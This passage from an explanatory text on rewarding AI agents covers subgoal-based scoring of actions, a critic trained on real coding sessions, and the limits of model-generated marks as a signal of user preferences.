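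Shang and colleagues try to improve the marks by changing the segments. Their program groups consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal, using the agent's own account of what it is doing. A model scores each action in light of what happens later in the group, then scores the group's contribution to the task. The final score combines the two:

action's reward = action score · [ε + (1 − ε) · group score]

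The constant ε keeps a useful action from losing all credit when its group fails. If ε were 0.2, a well-executed action with a score of 0.8 in a group with a score of 0.4 would receive 0.42. This method classified 81.2% of actions correctly, compared with 67.3% and 70.8% for the same underlying model with two simpler sets of instructions. Organising the evidence by subgoal therefore helped, but it required several more model calls per session.

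Coding sessions divide more naturally into segments. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start a segment at each user request and end it when the agent signals that the work is finished. They collected about 152,000 segments from real use. Only 4% had a record of how much of the agent's code remained in the final version, and 6% of whether the project accepted the change.

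To learn from the rest, the researchers had a language model label every segment for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a smaller model, the critic, to predict these features and success. When the critic picked one of eight attempts at a standard coding problem, it beat a random pick by 15.9 percentage points on problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

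Critics trained only on standard coding problems did no better than guessing on real sessions. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a successful segment above a failed one, was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Passing automatic tests is evidently a poor predictor of whether people keep the code.

### When the marks come from a model

Using a model to do the marking saves the user effort, but the marks may not reflect the user's preferences. Suppose a model marks a fast overtaking manoeuvre as bad because speed is risky. If it would give the same mark whether the passenger loves or hates speed, the expected information gain about that passenger's weights is zero, however many such marks the learner receives. This matters little for checking a line of algebra, but a lot for deciding how a car should drive.

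The user's preference therefore has to enter somewhere else, such as the weights. Wu and colleagues produced shorter, more direct answers by raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, and longer, more complete ones by lowering it to 0.2, without collecting any new marks. A user could set such weights through a few pairwise choices and leave the marking to a model.

Users' ordinary behavior is another source of feedback. Eight of the features Wang and colleagues use record the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. In their data, segments followed by a request to remove or reverse the work had a success rate 13 points lower, measured by how much code survived. Such messages express a preference and require no extra effort from the user, but silence is ambiguous because some dissatisfied users leave without saying anything.

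A designer can also have the user mark a small sample of segments and compare those marks with the model's. As with held-out choices, 20 segments are too few, because if the marks agree on 16 of them, the true agreement rate could still be anywhere from 58% to 92%.
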